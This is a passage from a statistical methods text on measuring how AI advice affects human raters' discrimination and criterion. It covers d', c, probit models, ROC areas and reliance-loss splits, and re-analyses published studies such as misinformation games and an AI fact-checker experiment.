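The first row is only a rough guide. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, found that the usual interval becomes accurate at about 50 to 100 trials of each kind. With fewer trials, estimates of d' are also biased, by an amount that depends on the number of trials. Miller simulated experiments in which every participant had a true d' of 2.56, but half had 20 trials of each kind and half had 80. The group with fewer trials scored significantly better in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Aided and unaided raters should therefore judge equal numbers of items.

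An unbalanced batch gives a less precise estimate. At the same H and F, 500 judgments give a standard error of 0.13 if half the items are faulty and 0.21 if a tenth are, because the estimate of H then uses only 50 judgments.

Comparing two groups takes many more judgments, because the sampling error in each group's estimate adds to the uncertainty in the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting a difference of 0.3 in d' therefore requires a standard error of 0.107, which takes about 710 judgments of each kind in each group.

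That figure applies only if all judgments are independent. If each rater judges 20 items of each kind and judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement nearly doubles, to about 1,400. Reusing items has a similar effect, because a hundred raters who judge the same 20 faults provide 2,000 judgments of only 20 faults.

The criterion, c, is easier to estimate than d' because the one-half in its formula makes its standard error half as large. Detecting a difference of 0.3 in c takes only about 180 judgments of each kind per group.

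Suppose advice raises d' by 0.3 and lowers c by 0.3, and the evaluator collects those 180. The evaluator then has an 80% chance of detecting the shift in criterion but only a 29% chance of detecting the gain in discrimination. In 57% of cases, the evaluator will find a significant shift in criterion and no significant change in discrimination, although both moved by the same amount. The imbalance disappears if the advice changes only the hit rate, because d' then moves twice as far as c. But small studies will often miss a real gain in discrimination, so the evaluator should check the confidence interval around the change in d' before concluding that there was no gain.

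### An X-ray study with six people per group

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 students search images of bags for forbidden items with help from an automatic aid. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six students at each accuracy level. Every student judged 100 bags with a two-level alarm ("danger" or "safe") and 100 with a four-level alarm that added "warning" and "possible safe". In each set, 30 bags contained a forbidden item.

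With the two-level alarm, d' rose with the aid's reliability. With the four-level alarm, d' was highest at 80% reliability and fell to 1.87 at 90%, below the aid's own 2.56. Zhou concludes that less reliable aids should give graded warnings and highly reliable aids should give simple ones.

The data are too limited to support that pattern. The two alarms differed significantly at 90% reliability, by about 0.97 in d', but the 95% interval calculated from the published error terms is roughly 0.4 to 1.6. Under the four-level alarm, the three reliability levels did not differ significantly (p = 0.23), so the peak at 80% may only reflect which six students were in each group. Zhou suggests that the intermediate messages caused confusion at 90% reliability. Under the study's settings, each student at that level saw such messages on about 16 bags, only five of which contained a forbidden item.

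The conference's abstract page for *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* reports a significant overall effect of alarm type (F = 10.88), but the full paper reports no significant effect (F = 0.93).

A larger sample would not have fixed the study's other problems. Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, even though the experiment measured, among other things, whether people do worse than the aid. Nobody worked without the aid, so the study has no baseline for the aid's effect. Students were told to be as accurate as possible, which treats a missed weapon and a needless bag check as equally bad, yet Zhou writes that in security a miss is far worse. The paper also reports no criterion, so a reader cannot tell whether either alarm made the students more willing to call a bag dangerous.

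## Estimating sensitivity and criterion from the data

An evaluator can calculate d' and c for each rater in a spreadsheet. To test whether advice changed sensitivity, the evaluator also needs a regression model, because raters differ in how readily they reject work and items differ in how suspicious they look.

### From counts to d' and c

Suppose a rater rejects all 20 faulty items in a test and 4 of the 20 sound ones. H is 100%, and z has no finite value there. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total:

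H = 20.5/21 = 97.6% and F = 4.5/21 = 21.4%

d' = 1.98 − (−0.79) = 2.77

c = −½ × (1.98 − 0.79) = −0.59

Wixted's alternative changes only the extreme rate, replacing a hit rate of 100% with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of faulty items. Here that gives H = 97.5% and d' = 2.80. The choice between the two corrections rarely matters much, but the evaluator should make it before seeing the data. Landy cites a finding that adding the half to every rater's counts gives less biased results than correcting only the extreme rates. In Landy's example of 47 hits and 21 false alarms on 60 trials of each kind, adding the half lowers d' only from 1.17 to 1.15.

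The correction changes d' more when each rater judges few items. A rater who rejects four of five faulty items and one of five sound ones has a d' of 1.68 without the correction and 1.35 with it. This is another reason to give aided and unaided raters equal numbers of items.

### A regression with the same two quantities

Probit regression analyses all the verdicts together and needs no correction for individual raters. It predicts z of the probability that a rater rejects an item. Let S be +½ for a faulty item and −½ for a sound one, and let A be 1 with advice and 0 without. The simplest version of the model is

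z(probability of rejection) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂A + β₃(S × A)

Without advice, the right-hand side is β₀ + ½β₁ = z(H) for a faulty item and β₀ − ½β₁ = z(F) for a sound one. Subtracting the second from the first shows that β₁ is d', and averaging them shows that β₀ is −c. The same steps with A set to 1 give the meaning of the other two coefficients. The last two columns of the table show the model applied to the earlier rater whose hit rate rises from 70% to 80% with advice.

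| Coefficient | Meaning | False alarms stay at 30% | False alarms rise to 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Unaided criterion, with its sign reversed | 0 | 0 |
| β₁ | Unaided d' | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| β₂ | Change in criterion, with its sign reversed | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| β₃ | Change in d' | 0.32 | −0.01 |

The interaction, β₃, is therefore the test of whether advice changed sensitivity. A positive β₂ means that advice made raters readier to reject.

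Many statistics packages code a variable like S as 0 and 1 by default. With this coding, the interaction stays the same, but β₂ becomes the change in z(F). In the third column β₂ would be zero, and an evaluator could wrongly report that the criterion had not moved.

The full model adds effects for each rater i and each item j:

z(probability of rejection) = (β₀ + rᵢ + kⱼ) + (β₁ + sᵢ)S + (β₂ + tᵢ + mⱼ)A + (β₃ + vᵢ)(S × A)

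Here rᵢ is how much readier rater i is to reject than the average rater, and sᵢ is how much better they discriminate. The terms tᵢ and vᵢ let the effect of advice differ between raters, and the evaluator can estimate them only if each rater works both with and without advice. The term kⱼ is how suspicious item j looks compared with others of its kind, and mⱼ is how far advice moved verdicts on it, which depends on whether the advice was right. The model treats each set of effects as draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. In the R package lme4, the formula is `reject ~ S * A + (S * A | rater) + (A | item)`, with a probit link.

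Leaving out the item effects makes the results look more certain than they are, because verdicts on the same item are not independent. Chen and colleagues accounted for this by clustering the standard errors by item in a logistic regression. Logistic regression is a reasonable substitute, but its coefficients are on a different scale. For the unaided 70% rater, β₁ would be 1.69 instead of 1.05.

Item effects also change the scale of the probit model. They remove the variation between items from the spread of the two curves, so β₁ is larger than the ordinary d'. The evaluator can convert β₁ to d' by dividing it by √(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the item effects. If σ is 0.75, a β₁ of 1.31 corresponds to a d' of 1.05. Without this conversion, two studies of equally good raters could seem to disagree because only one included item effects.

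### Pooling raters with different criteria

Pooling verdicts from raters with different criteria can underestimate their sensitivity. Suppose two raters both have a d' of 2, but one has a criterion of −1 and the other +1. The first rejects 98% of faulty items and 50% of sound ones, and the second rejects 50% of faulty items and 2% of sound ones. Together they reject 74% of faulty items and 26% of sound ones, which gives a d' of only 1.28. The pooled d' is lower because both raters are on the same bowed ROC curve, and the average of two points on that curve lies below it.

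Now suppose advice moves both raters to a neutral criterion and does nothing else. Each then rejects 84% of faulty items and 16% of sound ones, and the pooled d' is 2. An evaluator who used pooled counts would report that advice had raised d' from 1.28 to 2, although neither rater had become better at telling faulty work from sound. Advice could easily have this effect, since raters who are given the same labels tend to reach more similar verdicts.

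Calculating d' from rates pooled across raters usually understates how well the individual raters discriminate. Averaging the raters' separate values of d' avoids this problem if each rater has judged enough items, and the rater effects in the probit model avoid it otherwise. A reader who has only the overall rates from a published paper can calculate only the pooled d'.

### Faults that vary more than sound work

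The formulas for d' and c assume equally wide curves, but in oversight the curve for faulty items may well be wider, because some faults are glaring and others barely visible. Suppose suspicion has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for sound items, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for faulty items. The table shows what an evaluator would calculate for a rater at three thresholds.

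| Threshold | H | F | Computed d' | Computed c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 91% | 69% | 0.83 | −0.92 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 31% | 1.17 | −0.08 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 7% | 1.50 | +0.75 |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the computed d' from 1.17 to 1.50, though nothing else has changed. Advice that only shifted this rater's threshold would therefore appear to change discrimination, improving it if the rater became more reluctant to reject and worsening it if they became more suspicious. The probit model has the same error, because its β₃ is the difference between two such values of d'. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around β₃ but would not remove the error.

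### Hit rates near 100%

When a rater catches every fault, the correction largely determines d'. If the rater also rejects a fifth of the sound items, the corrected d' is 2.77 with 20 items of each kind, 3.41 with 100 and 4.13 with 1,000. With 100 of each, a single missed fault would lower d' by about 0.4.

A ceiling on the hit rate can also make a shift in criterion look like a change in discrimination. Suppose a rater's true d' is 4, with z(H) at 3 and z(F) at −1, and advice lowers their threshold by half a standard deviation. The false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 31%. The true hit rate rises from 99.87% to 99.98%, but in a test with 100 faulty items the rater will most likely catch all of them with or without advice. The corrected z(H) is then 2.58 in both conditions, so the computed d' falls from about 3.6 to 3.1, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that advice had made the rater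 worse at telling faulty items from sound ones.

The AI overseers that Chen and colleagues tested were close to this ceiling. Wixted argues for fixing the procedure when rates are extreme, for instance by making an easy task harder. Switching to a measure that tolerates rates of 0% and 100% only hides the problem. If the evaluator cannot change the items, graded answers may help, because a rater who rejects every faulty item may still be "sure" about only some of them.

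### Several points on the ROC curve from one scale

If the rater with unequal spread sorted items into four grades of suspicion, using the three thresholds in the table as boundaries, a single test would produce all three rows and show the steady rise in d'. Ratings of the work's quality can serve the same purpose, since the evaluator can treat each score in turn as the cut-off for rejection.

Plotting z(H) against z(F) turns the ROC curve into a straight line if both kinds of item follow bell curves. In this example the points are (−1.5, 0), (−0.5, 0.67) and (0.5, 1.33), which give a slope of 0.67. The slope is the standard deviation for sound items divided by the one for faulty items, here 1/1.5, so a slope of 1 would mean equal spread. Because both coordinates contain sampling error, Landy advises against fitting the line by ordinary regression and suggests a maximum-likelihood fit to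 the ratings, which estimates the curves and the cut-offs together.

When the two distributions have unequal spreads, dₐ is a better measure than d'. It is the distance between their means divided by the root mean square of their standard deviations. In the example, dₐ is 1.5/√1.625, or 1.18, wherever the rater puts the threshold.

The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random faulty item looks more suspicious than a random sound one, runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. A d' of 1 with equal spread corresponds to 0.76. The simplest way to calculate it is to join the points with straight lines and add up the strips underneath:

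area = ½ × Σ (Hₖ₊₁ + Hₖ) × (Fₖ₊₁ − Fₖ)

The sum starts where both rates are zero and ends where both are 100%. For the three points in the example, it gives 0.78, slightly below the true 0.80, because the straight lines between points lie below the bowed curve.

The size of this error depends on where the points are. For a rater with a d' of 2 and cut-offs at criteria of −1, 0 and +1, the true area is 0.92 and the straight-line area is 0.90. If all three cut-offs move up by 1, the points bunch near the lower left and the straight-line area drops to 0.87, even though discrimination has not changed. More grades reduce the error, and fitting a curve of the right shape avoids it.

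The evaluator should calculate the area under the curve for each rater and then average the areas, since pooling ratings flattens the curve just as pooling verdicts does. Curves with different slopes can also cross, so one way of presenting advice may be better for raters who seldom reject and another for raters who often reject, even if the areas are equal.

### Indices that claim to make no assumptions

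Researchers who distrust bell curves, or who have rates of 0% or 100%, often use an index called A' ("A-prime"), which estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single pair of rates. When H is at least F,

A' = ½ + (H − F) × (1 + H − F) / [4 × H × (1 − F)]

Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, use this measure to score the explanations that recommender systems give, and call it nonparametric. Although the formula doesn't mention normal distributions, it still assumes a shape for the ROC curve, because a single point can't determine the area under it.

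If the bell-curve model is right, A' depends on the criterion. At a d' of 2, A' is 0.91 for a neutral rater, 0.86 for one with a c of +1 and 0.79 for one with a c of +2, while the true area under the ROC curve is 0.92 for all three. An evaluator who saw A' fall from 0.91 to 0.86 would mistake the change in criterion for a loss of discrimination equivalent to a drop in d' from 2 to about 1.6.

Wixted points out that every measure based on a single hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F), including percent correct and H − F, implies a theory of how people reach their answers. For example, H − F stays constant along a straight ROC line with a slope of 1, but real ROC curves are usually bowed. Calculating the area under the ROC curve from many ratings requires much weaker assumptions than A' does, although it still assumes straight lines between the points.

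### Games that train people to spot misinformation

A dispute in psychology shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Bad News is an online game in which players pose as producers of fake news and learn six manipulation techniques, such as emotional language and impersonation. Go Viral! is a shorter game about COVID-19. Their developers hoped the games would work like a vaccine, and several studies reported that players became better at spotting misinformation. The usual evidence was that people rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing.

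Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, re-analysed five of these papers, covering 13 experiments and 17,867 people. They treated a true headline as the signal and a rating of "reliable" as the positive response, and drew ROC curves from the seven-point ratings. For each participant, they calculated the area under the curve and an index of response bias.

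Across the experiments, the area grew by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played the games and by 0.09 in control groups, most of which played Tetris. The difference of 0.08 was not significant (p = 0.61). The bias index shifted towards distrust by 0.57 standard deviations among those who played the games and by 0.16 among controls, a significant difference of 0.41 (p = 0.01). The games mainly made people more willing to call any headline unreliable.

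One of the original studies collected ratings of three true headlines but reported only those of the 18 fake ones, so its readers could not have noticed this. Reporting both would not have been enough, because on a bowed curve a shift in criterion can by itself lower ratings of fake headlines more than ratings of true ones. For example, a reader with a d' of 2 who moves from a criterion of −1 to 0 goes from believing 50% of fake headlines to 16%, but only from 98% of true ones to 84%. Some of the studies found this pattern, which does not by itself show better judgment. In a separate paper, Higham shows that comparing average ratings of true and false items has the same weakness, because the averages depend on where people place their cut-offs.

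In the largest study, with 13,564 people, the area did rise, from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of headlines. The true ones were facts that almost everyone knew, such as President Trump's wish for a wall on the Mexican border, and their average rating before the game was 6.1 out of 7. The fake ones were obscure inventions. General distrust would hardly affect the ratings of such well-known facts, so it would mostly lower the ratings of the fake headlines. An evaluator of AI oversight would have the same problem if the sound items were obviously sound.

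The re-analysis does not rule out a real gain in discrimination. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the games' effect on the area under the ROC curve, which overlaps the interval of about 0.1 to 0.7 for their effect on bias. Many of the experiments also used only two or three true headlines, so each participant's area was a crude estimate.

Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, collected new data with eight true and 24 false tweets. Four student teams each ran a version of one of the original experiments, with 353 participants in all. After people played Bad News, their belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in true tweets by 0.51. The area under the curve did not change, and in a Bayesian test the data were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on that area as if it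 had one. The bias index rose more among Bad News players than among Tetris players.

The main reply came from a group that includes Sander van der Linden, one of the developers of Bad News. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, using a hierarchical model of the same general kind as the probit model above. They found that both games and training videos improved discrimination without increasing bias. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, another team with links to the developers, report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that adding exercises with feedback makes the games more effective.

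The reply uses far more data, and its method better handles participants who judged few items. But Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise after training, combining them will not remove it. Stafford also cites an independent study that found more scepticism but no better discrimination. Researchers therefore still dispute whether the games improve discrimination, and the answer may depend on the headlines. Neither side's results justify the original inference from lower belief in fake headlines to better judgment.

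### Why a change in c does not reveal a change of strategy

A higher c can mean that the rater demands more evidence or that the items look less suspicious, and H and F alone can't distinguish these. Suppose the 70% rater sees a persuasive explanation with every item, arguing that the work is sound, and it makes all items look half a standard deviation less suspicious. If the rater keeps the same threshold, H falls from 70% to 51% and F from 30% to 15%. A rater who ignored the explanations but raised their threshold by half a standard deviation would produce the same rates. In both cases d' stays at 1.05 and c rises from 0 to +0.50, because c measures the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves.

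Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe this ambiguity in their own results. The games may have made players more sceptical, so that they gave the same headline a lower rating. Players may also have noticed that most headlines in the tests were fake and lowered their ratings in response, although this cannot explain the result for Go Viral!, whose tests had equal numbers of true and fake headlines. Or the games may have changed what players saw in the headlines. Respectable newspapers also use emotional and polarising language, so someone trained to look for it will find it in true stories too. A mixture of these explanations is also possible.

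Graded answers do not resolve the question, because a rater can shift every boundary on the scale at once. A more complex regression does not resolve it either, because the two accounts predict the same data.

A persuasive explanation changes d' if it affects one kind of item more than the other. If it makes only the faulty items look less suspicious, H falls to 51% and F stays at 30%, so d' drops to 0.55 and c rises to +0.25. The ambiguity arises when an explanation changes how suspicious both kinds look by the same amount.

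The number of mistakes is the same under either account, so an evaluator can compare the measured c with the best c and work out how much worse the decisions are as a result. But the remedy depends on which account is right. If raters have raised their threshold, the organisation might tell them how bad a miss is. If the explanations have made faulty work look sound, it should change the explanations. Asking raters for their reasons can help distinguish the two. Raters who approve faulty items and repeat a false claim from the explanation have probably treated the claim as evidence, although some may have decided before using it to justify their choice.

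## Splitting the loss in units of payoff

The probit formulas for d' and c assume bell-shaped distributions, an assumption an evaluator often cannot check. Guo and colleagues avoid it by using only the payoff from decisions, such as one point per correct verdict. They measure how far an overseer falls short of the best achievable score, then separate the loss due to the amount of reliance from the loss due to relying in the wrong cases. The method accepts any scoring rule, so a miss can lose ten times as many points as a false alarm.

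### Four scores and two losses

The framework treats a final verdict as a choice between the overseer's first answer and the AI's advice. When the two agree, there is nothing to choose, so the reliance level is the switch fraction, which is calculated only over cases where they disagree. The evaluator then needs four scores.

| Score | Symbol | Who earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | R₀ | The better of two blanket policies: always keep the first answer, or always take the advice |
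| Rational benchmark | R | A perfect reasoner who sees the item, the first answer and the advice, and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff |
| Benchmark at the observed level | Rₘ | The same reasoner, forced to take the AI's side exactly as often as the overseer did |
| Observed score | B | The overseer |

The appropriate reliance level is the unconstrained reasoner's switch fraction. An overseer above that level over-relies, and one below it under-relies. The two losses are

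reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

The denominator is the most payoff that combining the two sources could add over using the better one alone. Measuring the loss in payoff matters because a wrong reliance level can be harmless. For example, if the overseer and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level gives the same payoff.

### Ten disagreements worked through

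Suppose a rater checks whether claims are true, and the rater's first answer differs from the AI's on ten of them. Each correct final answer earns one point. The claims come in three kinds, and the perfect reasoner knows how often the AI is right about each kind.

| Kind of claim | Disagreements | AI right | First answer right | Rater switched | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
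| Quotations | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Statistics | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The rater switched seven times, so the reliance level is 70%. Always switching or never switching would earn 5 points, so R₀ is 5. The perfect reasoner takes the AI's answer on dates (4 points) and keeps the first answer on quotations (2) and statistics (3), so R is 9 and the appropriate reliance level is 40%. The rater therefore over-relies by 30 percentage points.

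To find Rₘ, the evaluator ranks the claims by how much more likely the AI is than the rater to be right, and assigns the top seven to the AI. These are the four dates, which earn 4 points, and the three quotations, which earn 1. Keeping the first answer on statistics earns 3 more, so Rₘ is 8. The rater's own score, B, is 6.

The reliance loss is therefore (9 − 8)/4, or 25%, and the discrimination loss is (8 − 6)/4, or 50%. The remaining 25% is the rater's gain over the baseline. The rater lost one point by switching too often and two by switching on the wrong claims. Claims on which the rater and the AI agreed would add the same amount to all four scores, leaving both losses unchanged.

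In a full experiment, Guo and colleagues match the reliance level separately for each participant. They estimate uncertainty by resampling the individual decisions and repeating the whole calculation. This can understate the uncertainty when many people answer the same few questions. The probit model needed item effects for the same reason.

### How much a perfect reasoner could know

The benchmark was easy to compute here because the claims fell into three kinds, but real items are often unique. If the evaluator treats every claim as its own kind, the data contain one outcome per kind, so the reasoner knows which answer was right. R rises to 10 and the appropriate level of reliance to 50%. The best score at the rater's level of 70% is still 8, so the reliance loss becomes (10 − 8)/5 and the discrimination loss (8 − 6)/5. Both losses are now 40%, although the rater's ten verdicts are the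 same.

Guo and colleagues call this overfitting and use the overfitted estimate as an upper bound on the true benchmark. For a lower bound, they group similar items into clusters and tell the reasoner only which cluster an item belongs to. Coarser information can't raise a perfect reasoner's score, so the true benchmark should be at least as high as this estimate. Using more clusters brings the estimate closer to the true benchmark but increases the risk of overfitting. Guo and colleagues check for overfitting by comparing the score on one part of the data with the score on a held-out part.

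Their main results use the upper bound. In a task with two answers, a reasoner with hindsight takes the AI's side exactly when the AI is right. This is the outcome-graded standard that the framework was meant to replace. But they also repeat each analysis with clusters and report that their conclusions hold.

A benchmark can also fail by being too coarse. In the running example, with half the items faulty, a reasoner who saw only the 70% rater's first answer and the 85% adviser's label would always take the label. R and R₀ would then both be 85%, and calculating the losses would require dividing by zero. The best rater with advice scores 85.7%, above the 85% ceiling, because a yes-or-no first answer leaves out how strong the rater's evidence was. For a similar reason, Guo and colleagues let the reasoner see the item's text when both answers are binary.

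The later version of their paper leaves the AI's explanation out of what the reasoner sees, on the grounds that it adds no information beyond the item and the advice. This is true of highlighted words, but search results do add information, so the benchmark would be too low for an adviser that provides them.

A high benchmark can also be unfair to the overseer. The rater in the example may never have learned that the AI gets statistics wrong. *Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) argues that an experiment must meet conditions on what it gives participants before their losses can be attributed to bias. We cannot tell from the discrimination loss alone whether a rater ignored useful information or never had it.

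### Hotel reviews, law-school questions and re-arrests

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. The first comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. People were right 51% of the time without help, and the AI was right 87% of the time. People who saw the AI's label reached 62%. Adding a heatmap of the words that most influenced the AI's label raised this to 72.5%, and stating the AI's accuracy instead of showing the heatmap raised it to 75%.

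The AI alone beat people in each of these groups, and the benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's score. People had so little to add that the experiment could hardly have shown a team outperforming the AI. Guo and colleagues also found that the heatmap and the accuracy statement led to similar reliance losses, but that the accuracy statement led to a smaller discrimination loss.

That result is puzzling, because the same statement accompanied every review and so gave no information about which labels were wrong. Lai and Tan's data partly support it. People who saw the statement followed correct labels significantly more often than wrong ones, while the difference in the heatmap group was not significant. The heatmap group followed 78.7% of all labels. Combined with the group's accuracy, this implies that it followed about 79% of correct labels and 74% of wrong ones, so its advice-scored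 d' was only about 0.2.

The law-school experiment gave people a better chance to contribute. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used 20 admission-test questions with four options each. The AI was right on 65% of them, and unaided people in a pilot were right on 67%. About 100 people per group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence as they answered, and some groups also saw explanations. All the advised groups did better than the AI or unaided people, but explanations didn't significantly improve results further. Explaining the AI's top answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations had increased blind trust.

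Guo and colleagues confirm that people in every group relied on the AI more than was optimal, but this lowered their payoff only slightly. The benchmark at their actual reliance level was almost as high as the unconstrained one. Guo and colleagues attribute most of the loss to people accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, and the analysis with clusters gives the same ranking. They suggest designing explanations to show where the AI is likely to fail, instead of trying to lower trust overall.

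Over-reliance may have lowered the payoff so little partly because each question had four options. When the person and the AI disagree and both are wrong, taking the AI's answer doesn't lower the payoff. This can't happen in a yes-or-no task, where one of them must be right. With the pilot's accuracies, independent errors and wrong answers spread evenly over the options, both would be wrong in about 15% of disagreements. Any reliance level from 41% to 55% would then reach the full benchmark.

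The original conclusion and the re-analysis are compatible. Explanations may well have made people more willing to accept any answer from the AI, as Bansal and colleagues thought, while most of the remaining gain in accuracy would have come from better choices about which answers to accept.

In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked lay people whether offenders would be re-arrested. *Beyond AI advice* reports 531 participants and profiles drawn from Pennsylvania sentencing records. One group saw the AI's prediction from the start, and the other answered first and could then revise. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering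 first may have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on the AI. This evidence is shaky, though, because one sentence in the appendix with clusters states that the group that saw the prediction from the start had the lower reliance loss.

Participants gave both a yes-or-no prediction and a probability, and Guo and colleagues conclude that participants did better on the probabilities. The scoring rule accounts for some of this difference. It awards 1 minus the squared error, so someone with no knowledge scores 0.75 by always answering "50%" but averages only 0.5 by guessing yes or no at random. Payoffs on two tasks are comparable only if the same knowledge gets the same score in both.

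### When nobody recorded a first answer

The 2024 version of the framework assumes that people answer each item before they see the advice. The later version assumes only that they could have. Two of the three experiments, those by Lai and Tan and by Bansal and colleagues, need the weaker assumption because they showed advised participants the AI's answer from the start. In the re-arrest experiment, only one of the two groups gave first answers.

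Guo and colleagues' formal set-up treats a first answer as a random draw from people's answers to that item. This works for the baseline, which needs only average accuracy, but it can badly distort the reliance level. For example, the 70% rater who never reads the 85% adviser's labels has a true reliance level of zero. Suppose an evaluator pairs each of this rater's final verdicts with the first answer of another 70% rater whose errors are independent. The borrowed answers conflict with the adviser on 360 of 1,000 items. The rater's verdict happens to match the adviser on 210 of those, so the evaluator would record a reliance level of 58%. The distortion shrinks if the same items mislead most people, but an evaluator who plans to use this method should still collect a first answer to every item.

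Even with first answers, the framework covers only a choice between two recommendations. It does not apply when an overseer rejects both and finds a third answer, or settles on a number between two estimates.

### The same criterion at different reliance levels

The first three overseers in the table are the ones from the comparison of metrics, for whom the advice is right in 70% of disagreements (q = 0.7). The fourth is more sensitive. The reliance level is a switch fraction, q × H + (1 − q) × F, so it changes with sensitivity as well as with the criterion. The benchmark is a reasoner with hindsight, who scores 100%. The losses are in percentage points of accuracy, and dividing them by 30, the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, gives the standard form.

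| Overseer | Reliance level | Accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 1, c = +0.5 | 40% | 60% | 30 | 10 |
| d' = 1, c = 0 | 58% | 69% | 12 | 19 |
| d' = 1, c = −0.5 | 74% | 74% | 4 | 22 |
| d' = 2, c = 0 | 64% | 84% | 6 | 10 |

The two overseers with a c of zero have reliance levels of 58% and 64%. The more sensitive one relies more because most of the advice is correct, and that overseer accepts more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. Training that raised d' from 1 to 2 without changing c would halve both losses, and an evaluator using the payoff split would report that people had also learned how much to rely on the AI.

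A shift in criterion can also look like a change in discrimination. Among the overseers with a d' of 1, the discrimination loss more than doubles, from 10 points to 22, as c falls from +0.5 to −0.5. If an overseer switches less often than the advice is right, the reasoner can swap each wrong label the overseer accepted for a correct one the overseer refused, which fixes two mistakes. The discrimination loss is then 2 × (1 − q) × F, regardless of H. The overseers in the first and last rows both accept 16% of wrong advice, so their discrimination losses are equal even though one has twice the d' of the other.

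The two methods also use different standards for the overseer's threshold. In signal detection theory, the standard is the best criterion given the overseer's own sensitivity. At a d' of 1 and a q of 70%, that criterion is −0.85. An overseer who uses it takes the AI's side in 83% of disagreements and is right in 75%. The payoff split compares this overseer with a reasoner who has hindsight and takes the AI's side in only 70%, so by that standard the overseer loses 13 points to over-reliance. If the reasoner knew only the AI's 70% success rate, it would take the AI's side every time, and the same overseer would count as under-relying.

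## A worked re-analysis: raters who check facts with AI help

*Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind study of raters with an AI fact-checker, reports its results as accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance. It also reports raters' accuracy separately for sentences the AI got right and sentences it got wrong, which is enough to calculate d' and c. The recalculation supports the researchers' preference for showing evidence alone, but gives a different explanation of what went wrong when raters also saw the AI's conclusions.

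### The sentences, the checker and the ten groups

Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating counted as the true answer.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, wrote a rationale for accepting or rejecting each claim and labeled the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common label. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave that label as the checker's confidence.

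Overall, the checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and unaided raters were right on 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. Using the raters' vote on those 280 sentences and the checker's label on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

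The main experiment tested whether the checker could still help people on the 280 sentences, where it did worse than them. Ten separate groups of paid online raters took part. One had no help, and eight saw different parts of the checker's output: its search results, the quotations it selected as evidence, its reasons, its labels and its confidence. The tenth saw a "debate", meaning two full outputs with arguments for opposite labels.

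Unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time. Raters who saw the search results and the selected evidence were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement (p = 0.023). Accuracy was 69.8% when reasons and labels were added to the evidence, 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with debate. The result for evidence was the best of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and it would not be significant after a simple (Bonferroni) correction, which would require a p-value below 0.006.

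### Two definitions with different baselines

The researchers define under-reliance as how often aided raters are wrong when the AI is right. They define over-reliance as how much more often aided raters are wrong than unaided raters when the AI is wrong. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were ready, Bridgers (2024) called these under-trust and over-trust.

Under-reliance is 1 − H and over-reliance is F − F₀, where F₀ is the unaided group's false-alarm rate. Subtracting F₀ removes the mistakes people would have made without AI help. Under-reliance has no such correction, so the unaided raters score 28.7% on it even though they had no AI to rely on.

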